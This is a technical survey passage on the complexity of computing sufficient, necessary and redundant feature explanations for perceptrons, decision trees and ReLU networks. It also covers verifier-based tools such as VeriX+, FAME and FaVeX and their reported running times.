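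A perceptron's decision at one input is easy to explain because each feature's contribution to the sum is known. At the input 1110, the sum is lowest when the free features are 0. Fixing only feature 1 then leaves a sum of 2, which isn't above the threshold, and fixing feature 2 as well raises it to 3. Sorting the features by contribution and fixing the largest first always gives a smallest sufficient reason.

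Checking whether a set of features is a global sufficient reason for a perceptron is coNP-complete. This is because a perceptron can encode the problem of whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a target $T$, which is NP-complete for long lists of large numbers. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the perceptron has one binary feature per number, weighted by that number, an extra binary feature with weight 1/2, and a threshold of $T+1/4$. If $T=11$, the features for 3 and 8 give a sum of 11, just below the threshold, and the extra feature raises it to 11.5, above the threshold. The extra feature can therefore change the output, so the other three are not a global sufficient reason. If $T=12$, no combination of the numbers adds up to $T$, so the extra feature never changes the output and the other three are a global sufficient reason.

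The puzzle does not arise for necessity. In a perceptron, raising a given feature can move the class in only one direction. By the earlier argument about monotonic classifiers, a feature is therefore always present in the whole space only if it alone decides the class. So a program only has to check that one of the feature's values guarantees class 1 and the other guarantees class 0. The test in the paper's appendix does nearly the opposite, rejecting a feature as soon as one of its values guarantees a class, but the table entry is correct.

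For a decision tree, a program can check whether a set $S$ is a global sufficient reason by comparing pairs of leaves. $S$ fails exactly when two leaves have different classes and the paths to them agree on every feature of $S$ that both paths test. The paper applies this proof to all decision diagrams, assuming that only one path leads to each leaf. But when branches rejoin, exponentially many paths can lead to the same leaf, so the proof covers only trees. For other diagrams, checking whether a feature is redundant over all inputs is as hard as checking whether two diagrams always agree, because a new feature at the top could choose between the two diagrams and would be redundant exactly when they agree. The known fast method for checking agreement is randomized.

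Counting is equally hard in both settings for perceptrons and networks. The example has 6 inputs in class 1 and 10 in class 0, so $6^2+10^2=136$ ordered pairs of inputs have the same class. Given this count and the total of 16 inputs, we can solve for 6 and 10. A fast program for counting pairs would therefore also give us a fast way to count single inputs.

### Necessity gets harder, smallest sets get easier

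For a ReLU network with $n$ binary features, checking whether a feature is necessary at one input takes two runs of the network. Checking whether it is necessary at every input means confirming that none of the $2^n$ inputs is an exception, which is a coNP-complete problem.

By contrast, deciding whether there is a sufficient set of at most a given size is easier over the whole space than for one input. For one input, there may be exponentially many candidate sets, and checking even one is coNP-complete, so the question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, $\Sigma_2^P$. Over the whole space, the minimal set is unique, as shown earlier, and consists of the features that can change the class somewhere. In the example network, three pairs of inputs refute the claim that two features suffice: 0110 and 1110, 1000 and 1100, and 1000 and 1010. The inputs in each pair differ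 in class but in only one feature, so the set must contain the first three features. A "no" answer always has a short proof of this kind, so the question is in coNP.

The complexity of checking whether a feature is redundant falls from $\Pi_2^P$ for one input to coNP over all inputs, for the same reason. For one input, a program may have to consider every sufficient reason that contains the feature, while over all inputs it only has to look for one input where changing the feature changes the class.

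The table also shows that hidden layers make three of the questions about one input harder to answer than they are for a perceptron. Of the questions about all inputs, only necessity becomes harder.

Bassan and colleagues call a model more "globally interpretable" for a question if the version for all inputs is strictly easier to compute than the version for a single input. By this measure, neural networks are more globally than locally interpretable when the question is about smallest sufficient sets. "Interpretable" is too strong a word here, because global sufficient reasons are often very large, and a list of 700 pixels doesn't help anyone understand the network even if it is easy to compute.

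### Three reductions for regions

To prove a question hard, one translates a question already known to be hard into it. For ReLU networks the translation usually starts from a logical formula, because a network can compute any formula on binary inputs with one unit for each operation:

$$\text{not }x=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),\qquad x\text{ and }y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1),$$

and "or" follows from these two. Let $\varphi$ be a formula with variables $y$, let $t$ be one extra feature, and let the network compute

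$$f=\varphi(y)\vee t.$$

This construction settles three questions about regions. The first reduction adapts the proof by Bassan and colleagues for the whole input space, the second restates a known result, and the third is derived here from the definitions.

**Is a feature always present in a predicted class?** An input is in class 1 exactly when $t=1$ or $\varphi(y)$ is true. If some $y$ satisfies $\varphi$, the input with that $y$ and $t=1$ stays in class 1 when $t$ changes to 0, so $t$ is not necessary there. If no $y$ satisfies $\varphi$, every input in class 1 has $t=1$ and leaves the class when $t$ changes to 0, so $t$ is necessary at all of them. Therefore $t$ is always present in class 1 exactly when $\varphi$ has no solution, and deciding whether a formula has no solution is coNP-complete. The question is in coNP because a single input that stays in the class when the feature changes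 proves a "no".

An even shorter reduction uses the network $f=\varphi(y)$ with an added feature that it ignores. Every input in class 1 has this feature exactly when $\varphi$ has no solution, but only because class 1 is then empty. The difficulty in this reduction therefore comes entirely from detecting an empty region. With $\varphi\vee t$, class 1 always has members, and the question is just as hard.

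Deciding whether an assignment guarantees a class is also coNP-complete, because the assignment $t=0$ guarantees class 0 exactly when $\varphi$ has no solution. The table already contains this result, since an assignment guarantees a class exactly when its features are a sufficient reason for any matching input.

**Does a feature set explain any input at all?** Split the variables into two groups, so that $f=\varphi(y,z)\vee t$, and let $S$ consist of the features in $y$. The set explains some input exactly when there are values of $y$ that fix the class for all $z$ and $t$. Setting $t=1$ always gives class 1, so the fixed class can only be class 1, and $\varphi(y,z)$ must be true for every $z$. The set therefore explains an input exactly when

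$$\exists y\;\forall z:\ \varphi(y,z),$$

and deciding such statements is the standard complete problem for $\Sigma_2^P$. Without $t$, the set would also explain inputs whose $y$ makes $\varphi$ false for every $z$, and the equivalence would fail.

An assignment thus takes one check, while a feature set without values requires searching through lists of values and checking each one. A set of 50 features has about $10^{15}$ such lists.

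Similar arguments give the complexity for each kind of region, shown in the next table for a ReLU network with binary features and two classes. The free features can take any values. An entry other than P again means that the problem is complete for that class. The first and last rows repeat published results, and the rows between them are derived.

| Region | Is a feature always present? | Is there a common sufficient set of at most $k$ features? | Is a feature redundant throughout? |
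|---|---|---|---|
| One input | P | $\Sigma_2^P$ | $\Pi_2^P$ |
| Dataset | P | $\Sigma_2^P$ | $\Pi_2^P$ |
| Box | coNP | $\Sigma_2^P$ | $\Pi_2^P$ |
| Predicted class | coNP | coNP | coNP |
| Whole space | coNP | coNP | coNP |

A dataset is similar in difficulty to a single input because a program can test its rows one at a time. A predicted class is similar to the whole space because both have the same minimal common sufficient set, and a feature that can change the class somewhere in the space can do so at some member of each class. A box is the hardest case in every column, since it can be as small as one input or as large as the whole space. An auditor who narrows the region to get a shorter common sufficient set may face a harder search, because a narrower region can have many minimal sets.

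### Global necessary reasons

The complexity follows a different pattern for global necessary reasons, which are conditions that every member of a class must satisfy, such as $v_1=1$ or $v_2\ne v_3$. Calautti and colleagues determine the complexity of checking whether a condition is a global necessary reason and whether it is a minimal one. Their results involve two small classes inside P, called L and NL. L contains the questions that a program can answer with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size, and NL is its counterpart for questions that ask whether something exists.

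| Classifier | Any global necessary reason | Minimal by cardinality | Minimal by inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | in L | in L | in L |
| Decision diagram | NL-complete | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | $D^P$-complete | $D^P$-complete |

The last two columns agree because both criteria select the same conditions. $D^P$ contains questions that combine an NP question with a coNP question, including minimality. To confirm that $v_1=1$ is minimal for class 1 of the example, one has to prove that every member of the class satisfies it, which is the coNP part. The NP part is to find, for each literal that doesn't follow from $v_1=1$, a member that violates that literal. For instance, the input 1010 violates $v_2=1$, and 1100 violates $v_3=1$. There are so few possible literals that the list of these members is short enough for NP.

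Necessary conditions are easy to check for perceptrons, although checking a global sufficient reason for them is coNP-complete. To test whether $v_1=1$ is necessary for class 1, a program sets $x_1=0$ and gives every other feature the value that raises the sum most. In the example, the sum reaches only 2, which is not above the threshold, so no member of class 1 has $x_1=0$. This test needs only the largest or smallest possible sum, whereas checking a sufficient set requires determining whether the sum can land in a narrow window near the threshold, which is the number puzzle.

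Finding a minimal condition takes polynomially many calls to a program that can check any given condition. Each check is fast for perceptrons and decision diagrams, so the whole computation is too. Calautti and colleagues conclude that using a logic solver is more or less unavoidable for ReLU networks.

### Real-valued features

The proofs of uniqueness and duality don't depend on the values that features can take. Bassan and colleagues explain in an appendix that the complexity of most questions about ReLU networks also stays the same when the inputs are real numbers. Earlier work had shown that finding an input with a required output remains NP-complete in this setting, so checking a sufficient reason remains coNP-complete, and the second-level results build on that check. The algorithms for decision trees also carry over. Completions can no longer be counted, because there are infinitely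 many.

Checking whether a feature is necessary at one input is the exception. It goes from P with binary features to NP-complete with continuous ones, because the output can rise and fall many times as one continuous feature varies. A ReLU layer can fold an interval in half, and $n$ folds divide it into $2^n$ pieces, one for each assignment of a formula with $n$ variables. Searching along a single feature can therefore be as hard as solving the formula. Checking whether the feature is necessary at every input in a region adds "for every input" before that search. The question then has the form of a $\Pi_2^P$ problem, one level higher than for binary features.

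The appendix also claims that the hardness results for perceptrons still hold. But *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for global redundancy in a family of models that includes perceptrons with real-valued features. The two claims can't both be right unless P = NP, and a direct calculation supports the later paper. With binary features, no subset of 3, 5 and 8 adds up to 12. If each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, the sum covers every value from 0 to 16, including the window in which the extra feature matters. A program therefore only has to compare the endpoints of two intervals. It can use the same comparison to check a global sufficient reason and to find the smallest one. The appendix is right about redundancy at a single input, because that question still involves sets of features, and choosing a set still means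 choosing which numbers to add.

### Additive models

A perceptron is a simple case of an additive model, which computes

$$\beta_0+\beta_1f_1(x_1)+\dots+\beta_nf_n(x_n)$$

and returns class 1 if the total is at least 0. Each component $f_i$ sees only one feature. It may be a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces), a small neural network or a set of decision trees. People often choose such models because they can plot each component and read the model from the plots. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz asked whether explanations of them are also easy to compute.

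| Values of each feature | Components | Sufficient sets for one input, including the smallest | Redundancy over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short fixed list | any | P | coNP-complete |
| Whole numbers in a large range | splines | P | coNP-complete |
| Whole numbers in a large range | networks or trees | coNP-hard | coNP-complete |
| Real numbers | splines | P | P |
| Real numbers | networks or trees | coNP-hard | coNP-complete |

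The method for finding sufficient sets is the same as for perceptrons. It finds the lowest and highest value of each component, ranks the features by how far each could push the total toward the other class, and fixes them in that order, starting with the largest. If a feature has only a few possible values, a program can find the extremes by trying them all, and for a spline it can calculate them. For a neural network with one real-valued input, even finding the maximum is hard, because of the folding described above.

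Finding the smallest sufficient reason for an additive model takes a polynomial number of solver calls, whereas for an ordinary neural network the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.

Checking redundancy, by contrast, becomes easier when values are continuous, but the paper's reason, that a feature is redundant only if its component is zero everywhere, is too simple. A model whose total never reaches 0 puts every input in the same class, so all its features are redundant whatever their components are. The polynomial-time result still holds if the program compares intervals, as it would for a perceptron.

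Dividing a feature into bands, which developers of such models often do anyway, can therefore make a hard question about one prediction easy to answer. The explanation then guarantees the prediction only for the model that uses the bands.

### Restricting the free features to realistic inputs

All the results so far let the free features take any values. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) instead limits the perturbation domain to inputs that a second model, a detector, accepts as realistic. In the paper's example, a decision tree tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Without a detector, finding a minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time, but the free pixels might form an image of a cat, and the tree's output for that image could rule out a set of pixels that is sufficient for every image of a digit. A detector prevents this, but recognizing all possible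 images of 0 and 1 may take a large neural network, and finding a minimal sufficient reason then becomes NP-hard.

The detector can make explanations hard to compute even when the classifier is a tree with a single test. Suppose the tree returns the value of a feature $t$, and the detector is a network that accepts an input if $t=0$ or $\varphi(y)$ is true. Take any input with $t=0$. The empty set is a sufficient reason for it exactly when the detector accepts no input with $t=1$, that is, when $\varphi$ has no solution. All the difficulty comes from searching the detector. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that, for a wide range of explanation types, the complexity of explaining the detector dominates that of explaining the classifier.

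A classifier and a detector of the same kind can be combined into a single model if they are neural networks or decision trees, but not if they are linear classifiers, unless P = NP.

Some questions remain easy to compute. For example, when features are binary, checking whether one is necessary at a given input still requires only flipping that feature and running both models on the result.

### Writing the questions as formulas

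Each question so far has needed its own algorithm. A query language lets a user write the question as a formula and leaves the computation to a general program. Arenas and colleagues introduced a small language of this kind, FOIL, in 2021. Its variables stand for partial inputs, in which each feature is 0, 1 or undefined. $\mathrm{Pos}(x)$ means that $x$ is complete and in class 1, and $x\subseteq y$ means that $y$ agrees with $x$ on every feature that $x$ defines. *ExplAIner* uses these to construct a formula $\mathrm{AllPos}(y)$, which is true if every completion of $y$ is in class 1, and a corresponding formula $\mathrm{AllNeg}(y)$. It then uses both to define $\mathrm{Suff}(x,y)$, which means that $y$ is a sufficient reason for $x$.

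Questions about regions can use the same vocabulary. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the partial inputs that define only feature $i$, as 0 and as 1. Feature $i$ is always present in class 1 if

$$\forall x\,\forall y:\quad \mathrm{Pos}(x)\wedge\mathrm{Suff}(x,y)\;\rightarrow\;(u_0\subseteq y\,\vee\,u_1\subseteq y).$$

Evaluating this literally means trying every complete $x$ with every partial $y$, and there are $3^n$ partial inputs, or 81 in the example. The single-feature test gives an equivalent formula:

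$$\neg\exists w:\quad w\text{ leaves only feature }i\text{ undefined}\;\wedge\;\mathrm{AllPos}(w).$$

FOIL can express the condition by requiring that $w$ contain neither $u_0$ nor $u_1$, and that adding any value to $w$ make it complete. Only $2^{n-1}$ partial inputs satisfy it, or eight in the example. For feature 2, the partial input with $x_1=x_3=1$, $x_4=0$ and $x_2$ undefined has both its completions in class 1, so the feature is not always present. No such $w$ exists for feature 1.

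On a decision tree, a program can evaluate $\mathrm{AllPos}$ in polynomial time, so one call to an NP solver decides whether the formula is true. Comparing pairs of leaves would also decide this, without a solver. The language guarantees an upper bound on the computation needed, but a method designed for one question may be faster. On a ReLU network, $w$ has only two completions, so evaluating each $\mathrm{AllPos}$ takes two runs of the network, but searching for $w$ is still hard, consistent with the first reduction.

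*ExplAIner* proves that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL formula is hard for that level, even on decision trees. It also proves that FOIL can't express "smallest sufficient reason". The proof uses trees that return 1 if the first $n$ features are all 1 or the last $p$ features are all 1. For the all-ones input, these two groups are the only explanations, so the smaller one is the smallest sufficient reason. But a fixed formula can count only up to some limit, so if both groups are large enough, it can't distinguish equal sizes from unequal ones.

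The ExplAIner language adds a relation that compares the number of defined features, and restricts how formulas may combine quantifiers. A program can evaluate any fixed ExplAIner formula with a fixed number of calls to an NP solver, however large the model. In a related language, Opt-FOIL, users define an order on explanations, and a program can find a best one with polynomially many calls. Both guarantees require that $\mathrm{AllPos}$ and $\mathrm{AllNeg}$ can be checked in polynomial time, as they can for decision trees and some kinds of logic circuit. For ReLU networks these checks are coNP-complete, so the guarantees don't apply, although users can still write the same formulas.

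### What hardness implies for one trained network

Worst-case results for a family of classifiers don't determine how hard the computation is for any single network. The networks in the proofs are built from logical formulas or number puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect such a structure in a network trained on loan applications. But there is also no theorem that the computation is easy for trained networks, so only experiments can show how long it takes for a given one.

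Unless P = NP, no tool can be both correct and fast on all ReLU networks. Every tool will sometimes run for a very long time, stop without an answer, or return a weaker answer than the one requested. The yes and no answers to a coNP-complete question can also need proofs of very different lengths. Two applications that differ only in gender and receive different decisions are enough to prove that gender can change a decision, but a proof that it never does may be enormous.

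The difference between coNP and the second level also matters in practice. For images with 784 pixels, the deletion method finds the minimal global sufficient reason, or a minimal explanation of one image, with 784 calls to a verifier. Finding a smallest explanation of one image may take exponentially many calls, and a faster verifier does not reduce that number. This is a good reason to settle for minimal explanations.

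Some hardness results depend on details that real models lack. The number puzzle, for example, is hard only when the numbers are large. If a perceptron has 1,000 binary features and stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, the weighted sum can take at most 255,001 values. A program can list the reachable values by adding one feature at a time, in about 255 million steps, and then use the list to check whether a set of features is a global sufficient reason. This shortcut doesn't work for ReLU networks. The units that compute "not" and "and" need only weights of 1 and −1, so storing the weights with fewer digits doesn't remove the worst cases.

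## Answering the questions on real neural networks

To measure how long these questions take to answer for a particular trained network, one has to put them in a form that a verifier accepts. Most verifiers take one network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and search the set for an input whose output meets the condition.

### From questions to queries

The question of whether a feature assignment guarantees a class already has this form. The user fixes the assigned features, lets the others range freely, and asks for an input in any other class. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same query to explain a single image. Its tool, VeriX+, holds some pixels at their values in the image, lets each of the others change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, and checks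 whether another class can overtake the predicted one. It makes a separate query for each rival class, starting with the one that scores highest on the image, which is the most likely to overtake.

Whether a Boolean feature $i$ is always present in a region $R$ depends on pairs of inputs, so the query needs two copies of the network. The copies share every input except $i$, which is 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The query asks for a solution to

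$$x\in R,\qquad f(x_{i\to 0})=f(x_{i\to 1}).$$

A solution is an input that fails the single-feature test, so it has an explanation that omits $i$. If the verifier proves that there is no solution, feature $i$ is always present.

Take class 1 of the example network as the region. For feature 2, both copies are in class 1 if

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_3-2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_3-1)>0.$$

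One solution is $x_1=x_3=1$, so 1110 has an explanation without feature 2. For feature 1, the two conditions are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+x_3-2)>0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+x_3)>0$. The first cannot hold because $x_2+x_3$ is at most 2, so every explanation includes feature 1.

A verifier that accepts only one network can still run this query, because the two copies can be combined into a single network with twice as many units. If the copies output $a$ and $b$, the smaller output, $\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, is positive exactly when both copies predict class 1.

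To check whether $S$ is a common sufficient set, the two copies of the network share only the features in $S$. One copy receives an input from the region and the other an input from the perturbation domain. The query has a solution if the copies can output different classes. If it has none, $S$ is sufficient throughout the region. The deletion method makes one such query for each feature.

| Question | Copies | Shared features | The query asks for | If there is no solution |
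|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an assignment guarantee a class? | 1 | – | a matching input in another class | it does |
| Is Boolean feature $i$ always present in the region? | 2 | all except $i$ | the same class | it is |
| Can feature $i$ change the class anywhere in the whole space? | 2 | all except $i$ | different classes | it is redundant everywhere |
| Is $S$ a common sufficient set for the region? | 2 | $S$ | different classes | it is |

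With ten classes, the second question takes up to ten queries, one for each class that both copies might return. The fourth question takes up to 90 queries, one for each ordered pair of different classes.

Many verifiers treat every input as a real number, which can cause problems with binary features. If such a verifier proves that no solution exists between 0 and 1, the proof also covers 0 and 1, but a solution it returns may be fractional and therefore meaningless. In the earlier network that computes parity, both features are always present, but if $x_2$ may take any value from 0 to 1, the query for feature 1 has the solution $x_2=0.5$, at which both copies output 0.5. The verifier then has to try $x_2=0$ and $x_2=1$ separately, or use a solver that handles whole numbers.

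### Why two copies are harder than one

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses a verifier that is typical of current ones. The verifier first computes bounds on the outputs. If the bounds don't settle the query, it picks a ReLU unit that could be either active or inactive, splits the query into these two cases, and computes new bounds for each. With $m$ undecided units, this splitting may produce $2^m$ cases. A second copy of the network can double the number of undecided units, which squares the number of possible cases.

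The inputs also vary more in a query about a region than in a query about one image. With one image, each free pixel stays close to a known value, so many units are always active or always inactive. A query about a region lets the shared features vary too, and if the region is the whole input space, few units are likely to stay in one state.

A third difficulty is that bounds computed separately for each copy don't capture how the copies' values are related. Suppose the features of the example network can take any value from 0 to 1, and the query is whether {1,2,3} is a global sufficient reason. The copies share the first three features and differ only in $x_4$, which has weight zero, so their outputs are always equal. But the quantity inside the ReLU, $2x_1+x_2+x_3-2$, ranges from −2 to 2 in each copy. From these ranges alone, the verifier can't rule out that one copy is in class 1 while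 the other is in class 0. To rule this out, it has to bound the difference between the two copies' outputs, which is always zero here.

A query about one image avoids this problem because the image's class is known. The verifier only has to bound the outputs of a single copy of the network and compare them with that class.

### A certificate for continuous features

If feature $i$ has a continuous range, the replacement value that changes the class may differ from input to input, and a standard verifier can't search for a separate value at each one. A user can instead choose one value $v$ in advance and ask the verifier to prove

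$$\forall x\in R:\quad f(x_{i\to v})\neq f(x).$$

This is an ordinary query with two copies of the network, and a proof shows that feature $i$ is always present. A failed proof does not show that the feature is sometimes absent, because another value might still change the class of the inputs whose class $v$ did not change.

The proof fails if the region contains an input that already has $x_i=v$, because the replacement leaves that input unchanged. A box in which feature $i$ covers its full range therefore has no certificate that uses a single value. This is easy to avoid by dividing the region by predicted class and choosing a value for each part. By the earlier rule for combining regions, a feature that is always present in each part is always present in the whole.

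For example, suppose the features of the example network range from 0 to 1, and the region is the box with $x_2\ge0.5$ and $x_3\ge0.6$. For inputs in class 1, replacing $x_1$ with 0 puts the quantity inside the ReLU between −0.9 and 0, so the class becomes 0. For inputs in class 0, replacing $x_1$ with 1 puts the quantity between 1.1 and 2, so the class becomes 1. Simple ranges are therefore enough to prove that feature 1 is always present in the box.

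When the region is an entire predicted class, one copy of the network is enough to check the certificate for $v$. By the same reasoning as for required values, the certificate holds exactly when no input with $x_i=v$ belongs to the class.

A certificate can also use several values. With $k$ values, the query is whether the region contains an input whose class stays the same under all $k$ replacements. If it doesn't, then for each input in the region, at least one replacement changes the class. The query requires $k+1$ copies of the network, so it soon takes a lot of computation.

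To refute the claim that a continuous feature $i$ is always present, a user can check a candidate input with one copy of the network in which only feature $i$ is free. Such queries are usually among the easiest for a verifier, though they can still be hard in the worst case.

### What sampling can settle

Anyone who can run the network can test a Boolean feature for always-presence without a verifier, by applying the single-feature test to random inputs from the region. One failure shows that the feature is not always present, so a feature that fails at a typical input needs no further checking.

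If the class changes at all $m$ inputs drawn, exceptions may still exist, but they can't be common. Suppose a share $p$ of the region's inputs are exceptions. The probability of missing them all is

$$(1-p)^m\le e^{-pm}.$$

This is at most $\eta$ once $p$ reaches $\ln(1/\eta)/m$, so with confidence $1-\eta$ the share of exceptions is below that number. For 300 inputs and 95% confidence, the bound is $\ln(20)/300$, or about 1%. An auditor who tests 300 declined applications could then say that changing the exam result alone would alter at least 99% of such decisions. Getting the same bound for 100 features tested on a single sample, with 95% confidence in all the results together, takes about 760 inputs.

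Like the earlier estimate from samples, the bound applies only to the distribution the inputs came from, and no sample is large enough to prove a claim about every input.

Sampling is much weaker as evidence that features can be dropped. The earlier network flags a payment only when all ten of its binary features equal 1, so each feature can change the class at just two of the 1,024 inputs. A sample of 300 random inputs has only a 44% chance of including either of them. With 20 features, the chance falls below 0.1%. Sampling would then almost certainly make every feature look redundant, although the global sufficient reason contains all of them.

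The single-image experiments in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* show the same weakness. Bassan and colleagues report that only 25% of the sets from Anchors were sufficient on handwritten digits (MNIST), 17% on traffic signs (GTSRB) and 3% on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), even though the free pixels could change only slightly.

Random samples are still useful as starting points for a gradient-based search, which can adjust an input step by step until the copies agree or disagree, as the query requires. The search may find counterexamples too rare to turn up by chance, but like sampling, it can't prove that none exist.

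### Intersecting several explanations of one image

Another way to look for necessary features is to compute several explanations of the same input and keep the features they share. The paper on VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, computes ten explanations for each of two images, a "priority road" sign and a handwritten 0, trying the pixels in a new random order each time. No pixel was in all ten explanations of either image. Six were enough to leave no shared pixel for the sign, and eight were enough for the digit.

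Their purpose was to show that the order of the pixels matters, but the result also shows that neither image has a necessary pixel, because a necessary feature belongs to every explanation. Therefore, no pixel can always be present in a region that contains either image, as long as the free pixels have the same limits as in the experiment. The explanations must be sufficient for this conclusion to hold, but they need not be minimal.

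Finding a shared feature would have proved much less, because ten of an image's explanations may share features that the others lack. Consider a classifier with 20 binary features that returns 1 if the first feature is 1 or all the others are. When all 20 features are 1, the explanations are {1} and the set of the other 19 features, so no feature is necessary. The deletion method finds {1} unless it tries removing feature 1 first, which happens with probability 1/20. Ten random orders therefore all give {1} about 60% of the time, making feature 1 look necessary.

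Timeouts can cause the same mistake. If the verifier can't decide a query in time, the tool keeps the pixel to be safe, so it may keep the same unneeded pixel in every run.

The single-feature test takes one query per pixel with only that pixel free, while each of the ten explanations requires queries in which hundreds of pixels vary together, so intersecting explanations makes sense mainly when someone has already computed them for another reason.

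### How far tools for single inputs have come

VeriX tests one pixel at a time, which is slow. VeriX+ first computes bounds on the output when only one pixel is free to vary, repeats this for each pixel, and uses the bounds to decide which pixels to test first. It then tests half of the remaining pixels in a single query. If they can't all vary together, it divides them again, as in a binary search.

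Wu and colleagues tested both tools on the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out images that needed no explanation because no allowed change could alter their class. Each pixel could change by at most 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other datasets. On a convolutional network for MNIST, VeriX+ reduced the average time from 439 to 42 seconds, but the explanations shrank only from 106 to 101 of the 784 pixels. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the explanations shrank from 569 to 356 of 1,024 pixels. VeriX+ was slowest on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where it took 371 seconds and the explanations had 554 pixels.

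Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each query needs by shrinking the network. Their method merges units that behave alike on the query's inputs and bounds the resulting error, so the smaller network returns a range for each output that contains the original network's value. A set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network yields a counterexample, the method runs the original network on it. If the original network's class does not change, the counterexample comes from the merging, so the method splits some of the merged units and tries again.

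This took an average of 122 seconds on MNIST instead of 208, 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10 instead of 1,838, and 10,235 seconds on GTSRB instead of 23,504. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, it also gave better explanations, which averaged 204 pixels compared with 409 for the standard method.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once without choosing an order. It computes a linear upper bound on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. Freeing a pixel can raise this bound by at most a known amount, so FAME can free a group of pixels if their amounts add up to too little for any rival to take the lead. Checking each pixel separately would not be enough. At 1110 in the example network, features 2 and 3 can each vary alone but not together. After freeing a group, FAME computes tighter bounds for the remaining pixels and repeats the process.

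The next table compares FAME with the results that Boumazouza and colleagues obtained from VeriX+.

| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

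FAME was faster on all four networks, but its explanations were larger on one of them, so the claim that they are consistently smaller is too strong. The sizes for VeriX+ also differ from those that Wu and colleagues report with the same limits on the pixels. They found 180 pixels instead of 280 for the fully connected MNIST network, so comparisons across papers are unreliable. FAME's explanations may not be minimal, because its bounds are approximate. A final run of VeriX+ can remove more pixels. On the convolutional MNIST network, it reduced the average explanation to 114 pixels but raised the time to 34 seconds.

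### What happens on larger networks

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested their tool, FaVeX, on networks of very different sizes. FaVeX switches between testing pixels in groups and one at a time, reuses the cases into which the verifier split the previous query, and starts each search for a counterexample from the result of the last one. On a network with 100 hidden units, it explained an MNIST image in 48 seconds on average, compared with 146 seconds for binary search alone and 243 for testing one pixel at a time. All three methods returned explanations of 83 pixels.

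On convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLU units, explanations of the standard kind were valid guarantees, but there was no evidence that they were minimal. The verifier had 60 seconds for each query and found no counterexamples in these tests. Every pixel in the explanations was there because a query had timed out, so none had been shown to matter.

De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition. When a query times out, FaVeX labels the pixel "unknown" and lets it keep varying in later queries. Counterexamples are easier to find with more pixels free. If freeing a pixel leads to a counterexample, FaVeX labels that pixel "counterfactual". The final explanation contains both the unknown and the counterfactual pixels. The table gives averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one.

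| Network and data | Limit per pixel | Counterfactual pixels | Unknown pixels | Minutes | Minutes for a standard explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, MNIST | 0.25 | 160 | 94 | 10 | 45 |
| Smaller, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 210 | 252 | 19 | 150 |
| Larger, MNIST | 0.25 | 207 | 249 | 74 | 239 |
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 467 | 266 | 109 | 425 |

These networks are impressively large for verified explanations, but they were specially trained to be robust to small changes. An ordinary network of the same size might be harder to verify.

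De Palma and colleagues treat counterfactual pixels as more important than unknown ones, but their own nine-feature example shows that this may be wrong. The standard method returns {6,7,9}, while the new method labels feature 7 unknown and features 6, 8 and 9 counterfactual. Feature 8 can be dropped from {6,7,8,9} despite its stronger label, because the standard run proved that it can vary when features 6, 7 and 9 are fixed. The counterexample for feature 8 appeared only because the unknown feature 7 was varying as well.

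### Which techniques carry over to regions

Some parts of these tools would work for regions with little change, such as the bounds that FaVeX computes to order the pixels. For each pixel, FaVeX computes a lower bound on the predicted class's lead when only that pixel varies. If the bound is positive, the pixel is not necessary for the image, so for any region containing the image, the pixel is not always present, given the same limit on changes. A program could collect these results from a few images and rule out most pixels before it runs any queries with two copies.

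Testing features in groups also works for common sufficient sets, but it may not save time. De Palma and colleagues found that, on their convolutional networks, binary search was usually slower than testing one pixel at a time, because it has to split the groups repeatedly when explanations are large. Common sufficient sets are often even larger than those explanations.

The problem that FAME solves does not arise for the whole input space. If several features can never change the class individually, they cannot change it together either, as the earlier proof about redundant features shows. A program can therefore test the features in parallel, with a separate query for each, and drop all the redundant ones at once. In smaller regions, features can still interact as they do for a single input.

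Starting the search for a counterexample from the previous result should also carry over. When the deletion method frees one more feature, a pair of inputs that almost differed in class is a good starting point. In FaVeX, this technique increased the number of counterexamples found on MNIST more than any other. Reusing the verifier's cases looks less promising because it saved little or no time on the convolutional networks.

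Other techniques depend on one known input. VeriX+ checks the rival classes in the order of their scores on the image, but a region has no single order because the scores vary between its inputs. Merging similar units is still valid for a region if the error bounds hold for all its inputs. But fewer units are likely to behave alike over a large region than around one image, so the network would shrink less.

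All the experiments in these four papers explain one image at a time, and none runs a query with two copies of the network, so their running times don't show how long a question about a region would take. However, a time limit on each query makes it easy to cap the total in advance. With 784 pixels, two classes and a limit of 60 seconds per query, testing whether each pixel can change the class anywhere takes at most about 13 hours. The result covers every image, so the program needs to run only once. But most of the queries might time out, leaving hundreds of pixels that may or may not be redundant.

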